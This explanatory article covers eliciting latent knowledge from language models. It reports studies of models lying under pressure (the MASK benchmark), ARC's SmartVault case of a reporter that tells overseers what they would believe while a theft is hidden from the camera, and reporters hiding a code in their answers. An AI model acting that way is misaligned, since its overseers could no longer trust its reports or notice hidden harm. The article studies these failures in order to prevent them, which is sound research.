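# Eliciting latent knowledge from language models: the case for honest reporting, and whether answers can go beyond what people can check

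## What latent knowledge is, and when an answer can be checked

In artificial intelligence research, latent knowledge is information that a trained model holds internally and could use, whether or not it ever states it. It can arise as a by-product of training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a talk for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that learns to predict the next frame of a video. To do this well, the model may infer the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, although nobody asked for them and it outputs only pictures. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text, and along the way they may pick up more about medicine or chemistry than their answers convey. Elicitation is any method of getting latent knowledge into a form people can read, whether by asking the model, training it further or examining its internals.

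When people already know the answer to a question, eliciting it from a model only tests the elicitation method. The interesting questions are the ones they don't know the answer to, but for those it is hard to tell whether the method worked.

### From text to activations to output

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what each layer does. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list standing for "it" can take up whatever "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately, somewhat like a memory: when the list matches a stored pattern, the block adds stored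 content. Both blocks add to what is there and do not replace it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the state at layer ℓ is

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the final state, multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

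$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W\, h_L)$$

It draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

The lists of numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The last step turns the final state into a prediction of the next token, and the output reflects only that prediction. Anything else the model has computed about the text stays in the activations, which chatbot users don't see but researchers with access to the model can record.

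A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as true or false, from those recordings. In its usual form it takes a weighted sum of the activations h and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

To build a probe, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations at some layer. They adjust the probe's weights θ and offset b, leaving the model unchanged, until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. They then test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it.

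In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes of this sort as a ceiling for comparison with their own method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes trained on labels answered an average of 83.7 per cent of questions correctly, while the models' own answers reached 67.2 per cent after a correction for their bias towards one label. So the activations contained information about the right answer that the outputs did not reflect. It is less clear how much of the gap is latent knowledge, because a probe trained on labels may learn part of the task itself. A successful probe also does not show that the model ever uses the information the probe finds.

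### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

Suppose someone asks two models whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. (The question comes from *MASK*, Scale Labs' public page for a test of honesty in language models.) Both say yes. One has picked up this false belief somewhere. The other says no whenever it is asked neutrally, but in this conversation its instructions are to sell tickets.

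Both models say the same false sentence, so neither is truthful, because being truthful means saying what is true. The misinformed model is still honest, since it says what it believes. The ticket seller is dishonest, although its belief is accurate. Usage of these terms varies. Scale Labs uses "truthfulness" as another name for accuracy, the match between belief and fact, whereas *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the answer given. The second usage suits elicitation better, because the asker sees only the answer.

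The two failures need different remedies. The misinformed model needs better information, and better questions won't get the truth out of it. The ticket seller already knows the truth, so the remedy is to get an honest answer.

To tell such cases apart, a researcher must establish what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, the paper behind the test, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They ask each question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no questions they also ask two indirect ones. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compare its answer with its belief. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose strongly with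 the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, measured by whether models contradicted their beliefs, tended to fall (−0.60).

The definition infers a model's beliefs from its answers, so a model that gave the same false answer in neutral conditions as under pressure would count as honest but misinformed, even if it knew the truth. Anyone would notice a false answer about the mammoths, if not the reason for it, but nobody would notice a false answer to a question that people can't answer themselves. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so contradictory answers in two settings may both be honest. Ren and colleagues tried to guard against this by leaving out prompts that claim new evidence.

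An honest answer can also be wrong. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the model assigns the highest probability to, given what it has observed, and they use football referees to show how this can differ from the truth. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. He follows their report on an occasion when they are wrong, and nobody in his place could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but suspects them of taking bribes, so he overrules a correct report and makes the wrong call because he has misjudged the situation. Both referees are honest, but someone who cannot check their calls can rely on them only as far as their information and judgement are good.

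### Latent for whom

Whether a fact is latent depends on the agent, human or machine, because a fact hidden from one can be plain to another. Friedl and colleagues count a fact as observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when deciding what to answer. They count all other facts as latent for that agent, including those it can infer with some confidence.

Their historical example is Neptune. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, and astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. At that stage Neptune was latent for all of them, however good the calculation. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted place and saw the planet about one degree away. Neptune was now observable for Galle but still latent for a colleague without a telescope, who would have done well to ask him. An AI system with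 access to data its user lacks is in the same position as Galle.

A model can also have an advantage because it is better at interpreting the same data. In another of their examples, an autonomous drone steers by a camera and by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and streams both feeds to a human operator, so both receive exactly the same signals. The true shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both, since neither observes anything beyond the sensor readings. But the operator can't interpret the LiDAR readings, which arrive as sets of points, while the drone may turn them into good estimates of shape and distance.

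In the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge", "latent" means hidden from the person asking the question. The answer may or may not be directly visible to the model. If it is hidden from the model alone, there is no knowledge to elicit. If it is hidden from both, elicitation can work only if the model can infer the answer, as the drone can. When the model cannot, an elicitation method may still return a confident answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no settled truth value for the model to know. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the value judgements in between. None of the methods tested did so reliably.

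What the asker cannot observe also limits training. Developers can reward a model for answers they can assess, but they cannot make the reward depend directly on a fact they do not observe. Better instruments sometimes let developers observe more, but Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that developers will ever observe everything they want to ask about.

### A scale of checkability

Questions whose answers the asker lacks differ a great deal in how the answers might be confirmed.

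| Grade | What establishes that the answer is correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | A person's own knowledge or a short calculation | Does 22 + 59 equal 237? |
| Checkable with tools | An instrument, a computer test, or a proof in formal language that a program verifies line by line | Does this sorting program work on every possible list? |
| Confirmed by events | Something that happens later | Will it rain here next Tuesday? |
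| Uncheckable | Nothing that people have available | Was the sun out one afternoon ten years ago at an unstaffed weather station that logged only temperature, rain and wind? |

An answer in any grade but the last is human-verifiable, meaning that people can establish whether it is correct with the means they have, including tools and later events. The grade depends on both the question and the questioner's circumstances. Neptune's position, for example, was an unconfirmed calculation until astronomers observed the planet one night. A question can also fall into two grades, depending on the answer. If a model's answer is that a program contains a flaw, and it names an input that triggers the flaw, anyone can check by running the program on that input. If the answer is that the program contains no flaw, a few successful runs are little evidence, and only a proof can confirm it. An event may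 also confirm an answer too late to be useful, as when people can confirm a model's warning of a failure only once the failure happens.

Whether the sun was out is an ordinary question that everyone understands. The logged temperature and rainfall may even support a good guess, but nobody can confirm it. Facts that human concepts cannot express raise a different problem, because people could not frame the question or understand a correct reply. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. If the AI sorts the world into categories with no human counterpart, some of what it knows may have no translation. Friedl and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that developers and model share one set of variables, and they concede that without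 this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be. ARC has likewise described its goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Christiano argues that success on these alone would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. The question about the sun is straightforward in this sense if the model knows the answer, even though people cannot check it.

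### Scoring a method without the answers

Researchers evaluate an elicitation method by comparing its answers with ground truth, the correct answers from an independent source. They hide the correct answers from the method while it works, then count how often it was right. This requires questions from the human-verifiable grades, but the method is most needed for the uncheckable grade, where the count is impossible. Canavan and colleagues score every technique on held-out correct labels, and they acknowledge that such labels would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability. They also used known answers before the final scoring, when they chose which layer of the model their probes would read by comparing results on a mathematics dataset. Researchers could not choose a layer this way for problems that no one can solve.

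A high score therefore supports a conclusion about uncheckable questions only if we assume the method behaves the same way on them. Friedl and colleagues give an example of why that is a large assumption. A model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts, all of them right. It could have learned to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. The two habits give the same answers, and so earn the same scores, on every example the engineer judges correctly. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where someone would want the model's help.

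A full test of a method needs to establish what the model believes as well as what is true, because the method could return a correct answer that the model never held or miss one that it did. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, its wrong answers may be lies or something closer to a reflex.

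Studies of latent knowledge deal with the lack of known answers in different ways. Theoretical work analyses what a training procedure could guarantee under stated assumptions, without scoring answers. Label-free methods, such as that of Burns and colleagues, train a probe on a model's activations without the correct answers, then use those answers to grade it. Experiments on concealment use models trained to hide something the researchers already know. *MechELK* (2026), for example, uses "quirky" models that developers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly while retaining the right answers. Work on weak or absent supervision withholds good labels on tasks where they exist, then compares the result with training on human labels, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues do in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Studies of released models, where nobody planted the knowledge, often rely on an indirect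 check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have one model describe an activation in words and another rebuild the activation from the description, and they treat a close match as evidence for the description. The remaining approach is to record a model's answer before anyone can confirm it and wait for a proof, an experiment or an event that can.

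## The argument that models should report what they know

People would not need special methods to draw out a model's knowledge if they could rely on its ordinary answers. The argument that they can't rely on those answers, at least on questions they can't check, starts from how developers train language models.

1. Models will come to know things that people do not know and cannot check.
2. Training a model to imitate human writing teaches it human errors along with human knowledge.
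3. Training a model on human approval rewards answers that look true to whoever is judging them.
4. On questions people cannot check, therefore, neither kind of training ensures that a model reports what it knows.
5. Some of those answers matter enough that people should have them.

The conclusion is that models should report what they know even where human approval cannot enforce it, so developers need another way to make them do so. The argument depends on the value judgement that people should have some of these answers. Facts about training could show that models omit or distort what they know, but not that anyone ought to do something about it.

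### A model that predicts the news

In December 2022 Collin Burns, first author of the paper on Contrast-Consistent Search, illustrated the problem with an imaginary language model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became very good at predicting articles that nobody had written yet, it would in an important sense understand the world better than its users do. Burns thought nobody knew, even in principle, how to recover what such a model believed.

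Reading the predicted articles would not be enough to learn what the model knows. Suppose a government has published a false unemployment figure for years, and the model can infer the true one from small inconsistencies across thousands of reports. When a user requests next March's article on unemployment, the model gives the false figure because it correctly predicts what newspapers will print. A more accurate model would only reproduce the false figure more reliably.

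People could easily check some of what this model knows. If it predicts that a bank will fail by June, they can wait until June, and developers can test it on past dates by keeping later articles out of its training. Events will show whether many of its forecasts were right, though sometimes too late to help, so the example supports the claim about uncheckable knowledge less directly than it seems to. The knowledge behind the forecasts, such as the true unemployment figure, may still be uncheckable.

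A model might predict articles well from patterns in how newspapers report, without representing unemployment itself, so good forecasts would not prove that it had worked out the unemployment figure. The claim that models will know things people cannot check is therefore partly conjecture, but it is more plausible because models have sometimes outdone human experts on answers that people could later confirm.

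### What imitation and approval reward

Burns and colleagues say that a model trained to imitate human text may pick up errors such as common misconceptions. They also tried to make models copy errors by placing a series of wrongly answered questions before a new one. Most of the models they tried were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. Errors in a prompt may work differently from errors absorbed during training, but the test suggests that models trained by imitation can copy errors and do not always do so.

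Imitation also doesn't have to limit a model to the level of the average writer. Different writers make different mistakes, and a model that has read all of them may do better than any one of them. If the prompt contains a series of hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor of text should predict a correct answer to the next question too. Burns thought this would probably work even on questions beyond human ability if the model knew the answers and someone could supply correct examples for the prompt, but people have no correct examples to supply for such questions.

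Chatbot developers usually add a stage of training in which people rate answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they rate highly. The ratings mostly favor true answers when raters can check them, but when they can't, a false answer gets as high a rating as an equally convincing true one. Burns and colleagues attribute this problem to the training objective rather than a lack of ability in the model, and they conclude that making models larger is unlikely to solve it. Greater ability might make it worse, because a more capable model can better predict what a rater will accept.

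A model trained on approval may still be honest about things people cannot check, having learned to answer truthfully where raters could detect false answers. But the ratings would be the same whether or not its honesty extended that far, as in the Alignment Research Center's SmartVault, a thought experiment about a security system whose cameras may show a diamond that a thief has already taken. The argument therefore shows that approval gives no assurance of honesty, not that models will lie. That is still a concern for someone who has to act on an answer.

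### Burns's dilemma

A developer could restrict a model to claims that people can assess. Burns pointed out that this restriction makes the model less competitive, but that without it, the model can make false claims that its evaluators cannot catch.

Suppose a banking regulator uses the news model. Under the restriction, the model reports only what an analyst could confirm from a bank's published accounts. This saves the analyst time, but the regulator learns only what its staff could have found themselves, and a rival developer with no such restriction can offer something more useful. Without the restriction, the model may predict that a bank with healthy accounts will fail within the year. The analyst cannot tell whether this prediction reflects the model's latent knowledge or is just the kind of statement that raters found impressive. If it is wrong, the error may not be discovered until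 the year is over, and by then the regulator may have closed a sound bank.

Some answers avoid the dilemma because they come with evidence that people can check. If the model points to a loan that the bank has counted twice, the analyst can look it up, even if she would never have found it alone. But a forecast may rest on thousands of faint signals, none of which means much by itself, so she has nothing in particular to look up. The model could also state how confident it is. Developers can train it to state its confidence accurately on questions with known answers, but they would again have to assume that this accuracy carries over to questions without known answers.

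Burns set aside models that try to obscure their internal representations. The dilemma therefore arises even for a model with no inclination to deceive, because its training never distinguished what is true from what its evaluators believe.

### Not lying, answering fully and volunteering

A model can meet a minimal standard of honesty by staying silent, since it then says nothing it does not believe. Asking it to be open as well as honest adds a duty to disclose, which can be more or less demanding.

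Suppose the model has concluded that the bank will probably fail. If it tells a customer that the bank is sound, it lies. If a customer asks whether the bank is sound and the model replies only that the bank meets the legal capital requirement, its answer is true but misleading. A full answer would give its actual estimate. If another customer asks only how to open an account there, the model would have to volunteer the information to tell her about the likely failure.

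Proposals differ in how much honest reporting they require. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have recognised as likely to be false. An evaluator can apply this standard without establishing what the system believed or intended, but must know the facts, so the standard is hard to apply to questions that people cannot check. It also covers only what a system asserts, so a system that stays silent does not breach it.

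Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for more than this in the documents that set out how their models should behave, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) and the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version).

| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Not lying | Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive, and white lies count | No lies by default, white lies included, but explicit instructions can override this |
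| Answering fully when asked | Claude may decline to answer, but may not mislead by selective emphasis or stay vague to avoid controversy | Deliberately withholding what would materially change the user's understanding is lying by omission |
| Volunteering what matters | A weak duty, which gives way if the information is hazardous, if a business has reasons to withhold it, or if it would not help much | Models should be forthright, especially about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential |

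Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than people usually hold each other to, for reasons close to the argument above. It writes that as AI systems become more capable than people, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them. Claude also talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree, whereas a typical rater might prefer answers that match the official view.

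The companies differ most over instructions from businesses that build products on their models. Anthropic allows a business to give Claude another name and to keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude. In OpenAI's example, a developer builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know which model it runs on, or to deflect. OpenAI treats "I'm not sure" as the right reply when a user asks, although it warns developers that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

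OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a question involves confidential information, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and disclosure of the secret. Lying ranks above disclosure because a refusal can reveal information. A user trying to reconstruct a hidden instruction could guess one word at a time and take each refusal as confirmation. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare, and it allows lies to protect instructions only if someone has explicitly marked those instructions as confidential.

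The same reasoning covers dangerous knowledge. If a user asks the model to confirm that certain chemicals combine into a weapon, OpenAI wants it to reply that it is not aware of any such use. A model that follows this rule gives the same answer as one that has never come across the chemistry, so a researcher measuring what models know would have to account for the rule. Anthropic lets Claude withhold such information, but its norm against lying would rule out pretending not to know. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the ranking in the entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, though the August revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

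These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the specification as defining how the company wants models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. A written rule does not solve the problem with approval either, because if a developer teaches the rule by having people rate answers, the raters can penalise only the lies they recognise.

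### Whether a model has beliefs to report

Honesty means saying what one believes, so a model without beliefs could be neither honest nor dishonest. Philosophers disagree about what having a belief involves. Some hold that a system believes a bank will fail only if an internal state represents that proposition and guides what the system infers and does. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold roughly that a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it is a reliable way to predict its behaviour.

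On either view, a sceptic can question whether language models know things. A system that predicts text needs to represent what people would say about the bank, but it may have no view of its own. Its behaviour is also an unreliable guide to its views, because the same model will write as a cheerful banker in one conversation and as a worried regulator in the next.

Burns wanted to know whether people could safely act as though a language model's answers were true. He did not claim that the models of 2022 had beliefs in a very meaningful sense, but he had reason to expect them to track truth in some form. Text that has been accurate so far is likely to stay accurate, so keeping track of whether a passage is true helps a model predict what comes next. He guessed that existing models tracked something close to what a person would call true, and that far more capable ones might also track what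 they themselves took to be true.

The argument about reporting requires only that a model hold reasonably stable information that it could use, whatever philosophers call it. If a model's internal estimate of the bank's prospects changes with every rewording of the question, the model has no single estimate to report, and Ren and colleagues' test of honesty counts it as having no belief. This objection therefore limits the questions on which we can sensibly demand honesty, and how much it limits them will vary with the model and the subject.

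### When silence is justified

An unlimited duty to disclose would be a bad rule. A model that reported everything it knew to everyone would pass one user's medical history to another and explain how to make a chemical weapon. Anthropic describes a less extreme case, in which a patient with a difficult diagnosis wants to talk it through without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. The premise that people should have some of the answers does not require an unlimited duty.

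The case for openness requires some way to tell justified silence from unjustified silence. When a model declines to discuss a bank, the user cannot see whether it is protecting a third party or serving a business that wants the truth hidden. After an open refusal, she at least knows that she may need to ask elsewhere, whereas a claim of ignorance suggests that there is nothing to find. The case for openness is therefore stronger against feigned ignorance than against refusal, even when both keep the same secret.

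The duty to report could also depend on who is asking. A model might withhold a hazardous detail from the public but give it to an auditor whose job is to examine what the model knows. This would address the concerns about privacy and misuse fairly well, but the auditor couldn't check an answer beyond human knowledge any better than anyone else could.

### Whether assisted judges could check enough

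The premise about approval assumes that human judgement stays roughly as it is, but AI systems might extend it. In a method called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that the judge can recognise a flaw once one model has pointed it out, even if she would never have found it herself. If one model argues that the bank will fail and the other that it won't, the debate may narrow to the value of a single loan, which the judge can investigate.

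If debate worked on every question that mattered, human approval would again reward true answers, and there would be much less need for models that are honest without that reward. But a debate has to end in something the judge can assess. Some disputes may not narrow to one item she can check, such as a single loan, and the correct side may need an argument that is too long or unfamiliar for her to follow. The two models may also share an error, which neither would then point out. Burns doubted that human oversight would help much in identifying what very capable models believe, and he preferred to look for properties, such as logical consistency, that can be tested without a judge.

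Experiments can partly measure how far debate can extend human judgement. People no longer have to take a model's word on questions that debate lets them judge, so the better debate works, the less they need to rely on the argument for honest reporting. The remaining questions would tend to be those on which people are least able to spot a false answer.

### Honest mistakes and questions never considered

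An honest model can still be wrong, but honesty is useful even on questions where nobody can catch the mistakes, because it changes which mistakes the model makes. A model that says whatever a rater will accept tends to go wrong where the rater can't see it, because training removes the errors that the rater notices. An honest model goes wrong where its information or reasoning is poor, whether or not anyone can notice. People can reduce these errors by improving the model's information, and they can get some idea of how common they are from questions with known answers. The two kinds of error may still overlap, since a model that learned from human writing may be weak in the same areas as its human judges.

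A model may also have the information needed for an answer without ever having combined it. The news model could predict every article about a minister without ever computing whether the sentence "the minister knew" is true. Burns took this worry seriously and compared the case to MuZero, a game-playing program that has concepts beyond those of human players but no connection between them and language. A model in this position has no answer to report, and searching its activations for whether the sentence is true may find nothing.

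Asking a model a question may be enough to make the model consider it. Burns suggested prompting a model to treat the text as possibly the work of a truthful and exceptionally knowledgeable author, which would give it a reason to work out what such an author would know. He thought it much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to say so, and methods that read activations would need only the former. In a reply to a commenter, he estimated a chance of about 75 to 80 per cent that very capable models would represent the truth of statements beyond human knowledge. Most of that estimate depended on his view that developers could easily prompt or train models to do this if they did not do it by default.

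## What theory says about training a model to report honestly

When a model has worked out whether a statement is true, its developers still have to train it to say so. The obvious way is to reward correct answers on questions that people can check and hope that the model treats all other questions the same way. In ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu looked for a training method that would work regardless of how a model reasoned, but did not find one. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that a broad class of methods cannot guarantee honesty. Both works are about guarantees, so a method that fails their tests could still work most of the time.

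### A predictor and a reporter

In ARC's thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault is full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The system relies on a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, people judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them.

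Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One may trap the thief, while another lets him leave with the diamond and feeds the camera a recording of the diamond. In both cases, the predictor forecasts video of a diamond on a pedestal. But to forecast the faked video correctly, it had to take the recording into account, so it seems to hold the information the owner needs. The owner could install more cameras, but a clever enough plan might defeat all of them. Christiano and his co-authors also dislike the idea of adding ever more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

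They propose asking the predictor instead. Developers attach a reporter, a second output that can draw on everything the predictor computes, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they could have the vault operated by a weaker AI whose plans people can follow and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They would label the resulting videos, adjust the reporter until its answers matched the labels, and then ask it about the stronger AI's plans.

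### Two reporters with the same loss

What the reporter learns depends partly on how the predictor works. Christiano and his co-authors chose a simple test case, a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow into a variable comes from something it directly depends on (one of its "parents"). The probability of any complete state of the world is then a product with one factor for each variable:

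$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i} P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

A variable may be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. The predictor takes the video so far and the proposed actions as given, computes probabilities for all the other variables, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. If the camera is going to show a recording, the recording has to affect some of these probabilities. People reason with their own net, which has different variables. They use the whole video and the actions to infer where the diamond is.

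A reporter could answer honestly by turning the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space. The reporter finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator. Another reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, including the part that the predictor forecast, and works out what a person would conclude from them. They compute different probabilities:

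$$\text{direct translator: } P_{\text{predictor}}(\text{diamond in vault} \mid \text{video so far, actions})$$

$$\text{human simulator: } P_{\text{human}}(\text{diamond in vault} \mid \text{whole video, actions})$$

Training lowers the reporter's loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. A common choice, with pᵢ standing for the probability that the reporter gives to the label of video i, is

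$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The figures in this example are invented. Developers label 1,000 training videos without a mistake, 900 with the diamond safe and 100 with an obvious theft. Both reporters give every label a probability of 0.99, so both have a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.010. The developers then ask about 1,000 plans from the stronger AI. In 40 of these, the thief takes the diamond but the camera shows nothing wrong.

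| Invented cases | Number | Direct translator correct | Human simulator correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, diamond safe | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Training, obvious theft | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Later use, people could tell what happened | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| Later use, theft hidden from the camera | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The human simulator is right about 96 per cent of the later plans, but the system does not pick plans at random. It searches for the plan most likely to look good. Suppose a genuine defence has a 95 per cent chance of ending with a diamond on camera, because thieves sometimes win, while a plan that uses a recording has a 99.9 per cent chance. The search will then choose one of the 40 plans that use a recording.

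Errors in the labels would make training favour the human simulator. If five of the training videos had fooled the developers, the human simulator would copy their mistakes and its loss would stay at 0.010. The direct translator would give each of those five labels a probability of 0.01, and its loss would rise to about 0.033.

With perfect labels, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, might still find the direct translator. Christiano and his co-authors thought this plausible because the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene, and translating may be the most natural way to use that result. But they wanted a method that works in the worst case, because they feared that methods suited to human-level systems could fail soon after systems passed that level, leaving little time to replace them. They therefore rejected a method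 if they could describe one coherent and possible case, even an unlikely one, in which the reporter gives a plainly false answer to a clear question although the predictor has the right answer.

### Better data and better-informed judges

The human simulator copies the judgement of whoever labels the videos, so developers might want a better-informed labeller. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who watches the video, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one, while the observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

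But a reporter could also imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, and its answers would match every label the operator provides. This reporter would still fail if the stronger AI exploited an effect in the camera's transistors that depends on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could help the judges understand more, through debate or by breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and his co-authors assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do as well as their abilities allow. Their counterexample is that the assistants might still need too much computation. Gradient descent gives the predictor whatever knowledge improves its predictions, whereas the assistants have to find explanations that people can follow. Training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than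 training one to predict the shape. They require a solution to ELK to use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers are likely to skip a safety method that needs much more. Within that limit, the judges may never know as much as the predictor, and the reporter could learn to say what the best-informed judges would say.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, uses an automated search to find the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. If it worked, people would have a model as good as the predictor's. But the best model for predicting videos might have no variables for diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could predict every frame and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

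### Penalties on how the reporter computes

If labels cannot separate the reporters, developers could try penalising complexity, but this may fail when the predictor is large. The penalty should favour the direct translator as long as mapping the predictor's variables to human ones is simpler than modelling all of human reasoning. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the predictor may keep growing and make the mapping more complex. If the predictor represents the world as fields, for example, the mapping must lead from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to objects such as people or diamonds. With a large enough predictor, this could be more complex than simulating a person.

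Developers might penalise computation time instead. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the human simulator has to reason about the whole scene to answer even one question. This works poorly if the training examples are easy, because the simulator then needs little computation while the translator has to search through a huge predictor. Christiano and his co-authors consider this one of their weaker counterexamples, because they could not rule out that a hard enough set of training questions would keep the direct translator faster.

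They also consider when each piece of information becomes available. The predicted video comes at the end of the predictor's computation, after everything that causes it. Suppose a thief hangs a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture tears long afterwards. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can answer only once the predictor has computed the tear, because the tear affects what a viewer will believe. A penalty on using late parts of the computation would count against the simulator here.

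The penalty would favour the dishonest reporter if the events happened in a different order. Suppose the thief first tampers with the camera so that no one can ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once he has tampered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may still steal it. The dishonest reporter answers "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. It can therefore answer earlier than the direct translator.

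Comparing a reporter's answers to different questions might also reveal dishonesty. Suppose the same tampering takes place in two nearly identical scenes, but the camera shows it in only one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only when people can see it looks suspicious. Developers could penalise such patterns, but a reporter could then learn to invent answers that pass every consistency check people know how to apply. Christiano and his co-authors suspect that some such strategy always exists, though they call their argument far from watertight. If the strategy takes enough computation, honesty might still be the easier option.

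The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to find better methods and received 197 proposals in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded $274,000, mostly for ideas that overcame all the counterexamples published by then. It also found a new counterexample to each main type of proposal.

One idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help another AI, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's activations. The true state of the vault should be useful for this. But wherever people are unsure of the answer, the reporter can choose answers freely and use its choices as a code. The code would give the other AI a lot of information without telling people anything true about the diamond.

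Another proposal was to penalise sudden switches in the answers. Suppose a thief raises a fake picture in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the movement falls between two frames of the video. His tenth attempt is almost the same as his ninth, yet the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty could work if small changes in the world always meant small changes in the predictor's activations, but they might not. If the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, inserting a "not" can greatly change the world a sentence describes while barely changing the sentence.

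Several entrants suggested starting with a predictor simple enough to translate easily, then gradually strengthening it and updating the reporter at each step. A reporter that starts honest might stay honest, because each update would be a smaller change than switching to simulating a human. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor may at some stage acquire an entirely new way of predicting. The reporter would then have to learn a new translation, and simulating a human for that part alone could be simpler.

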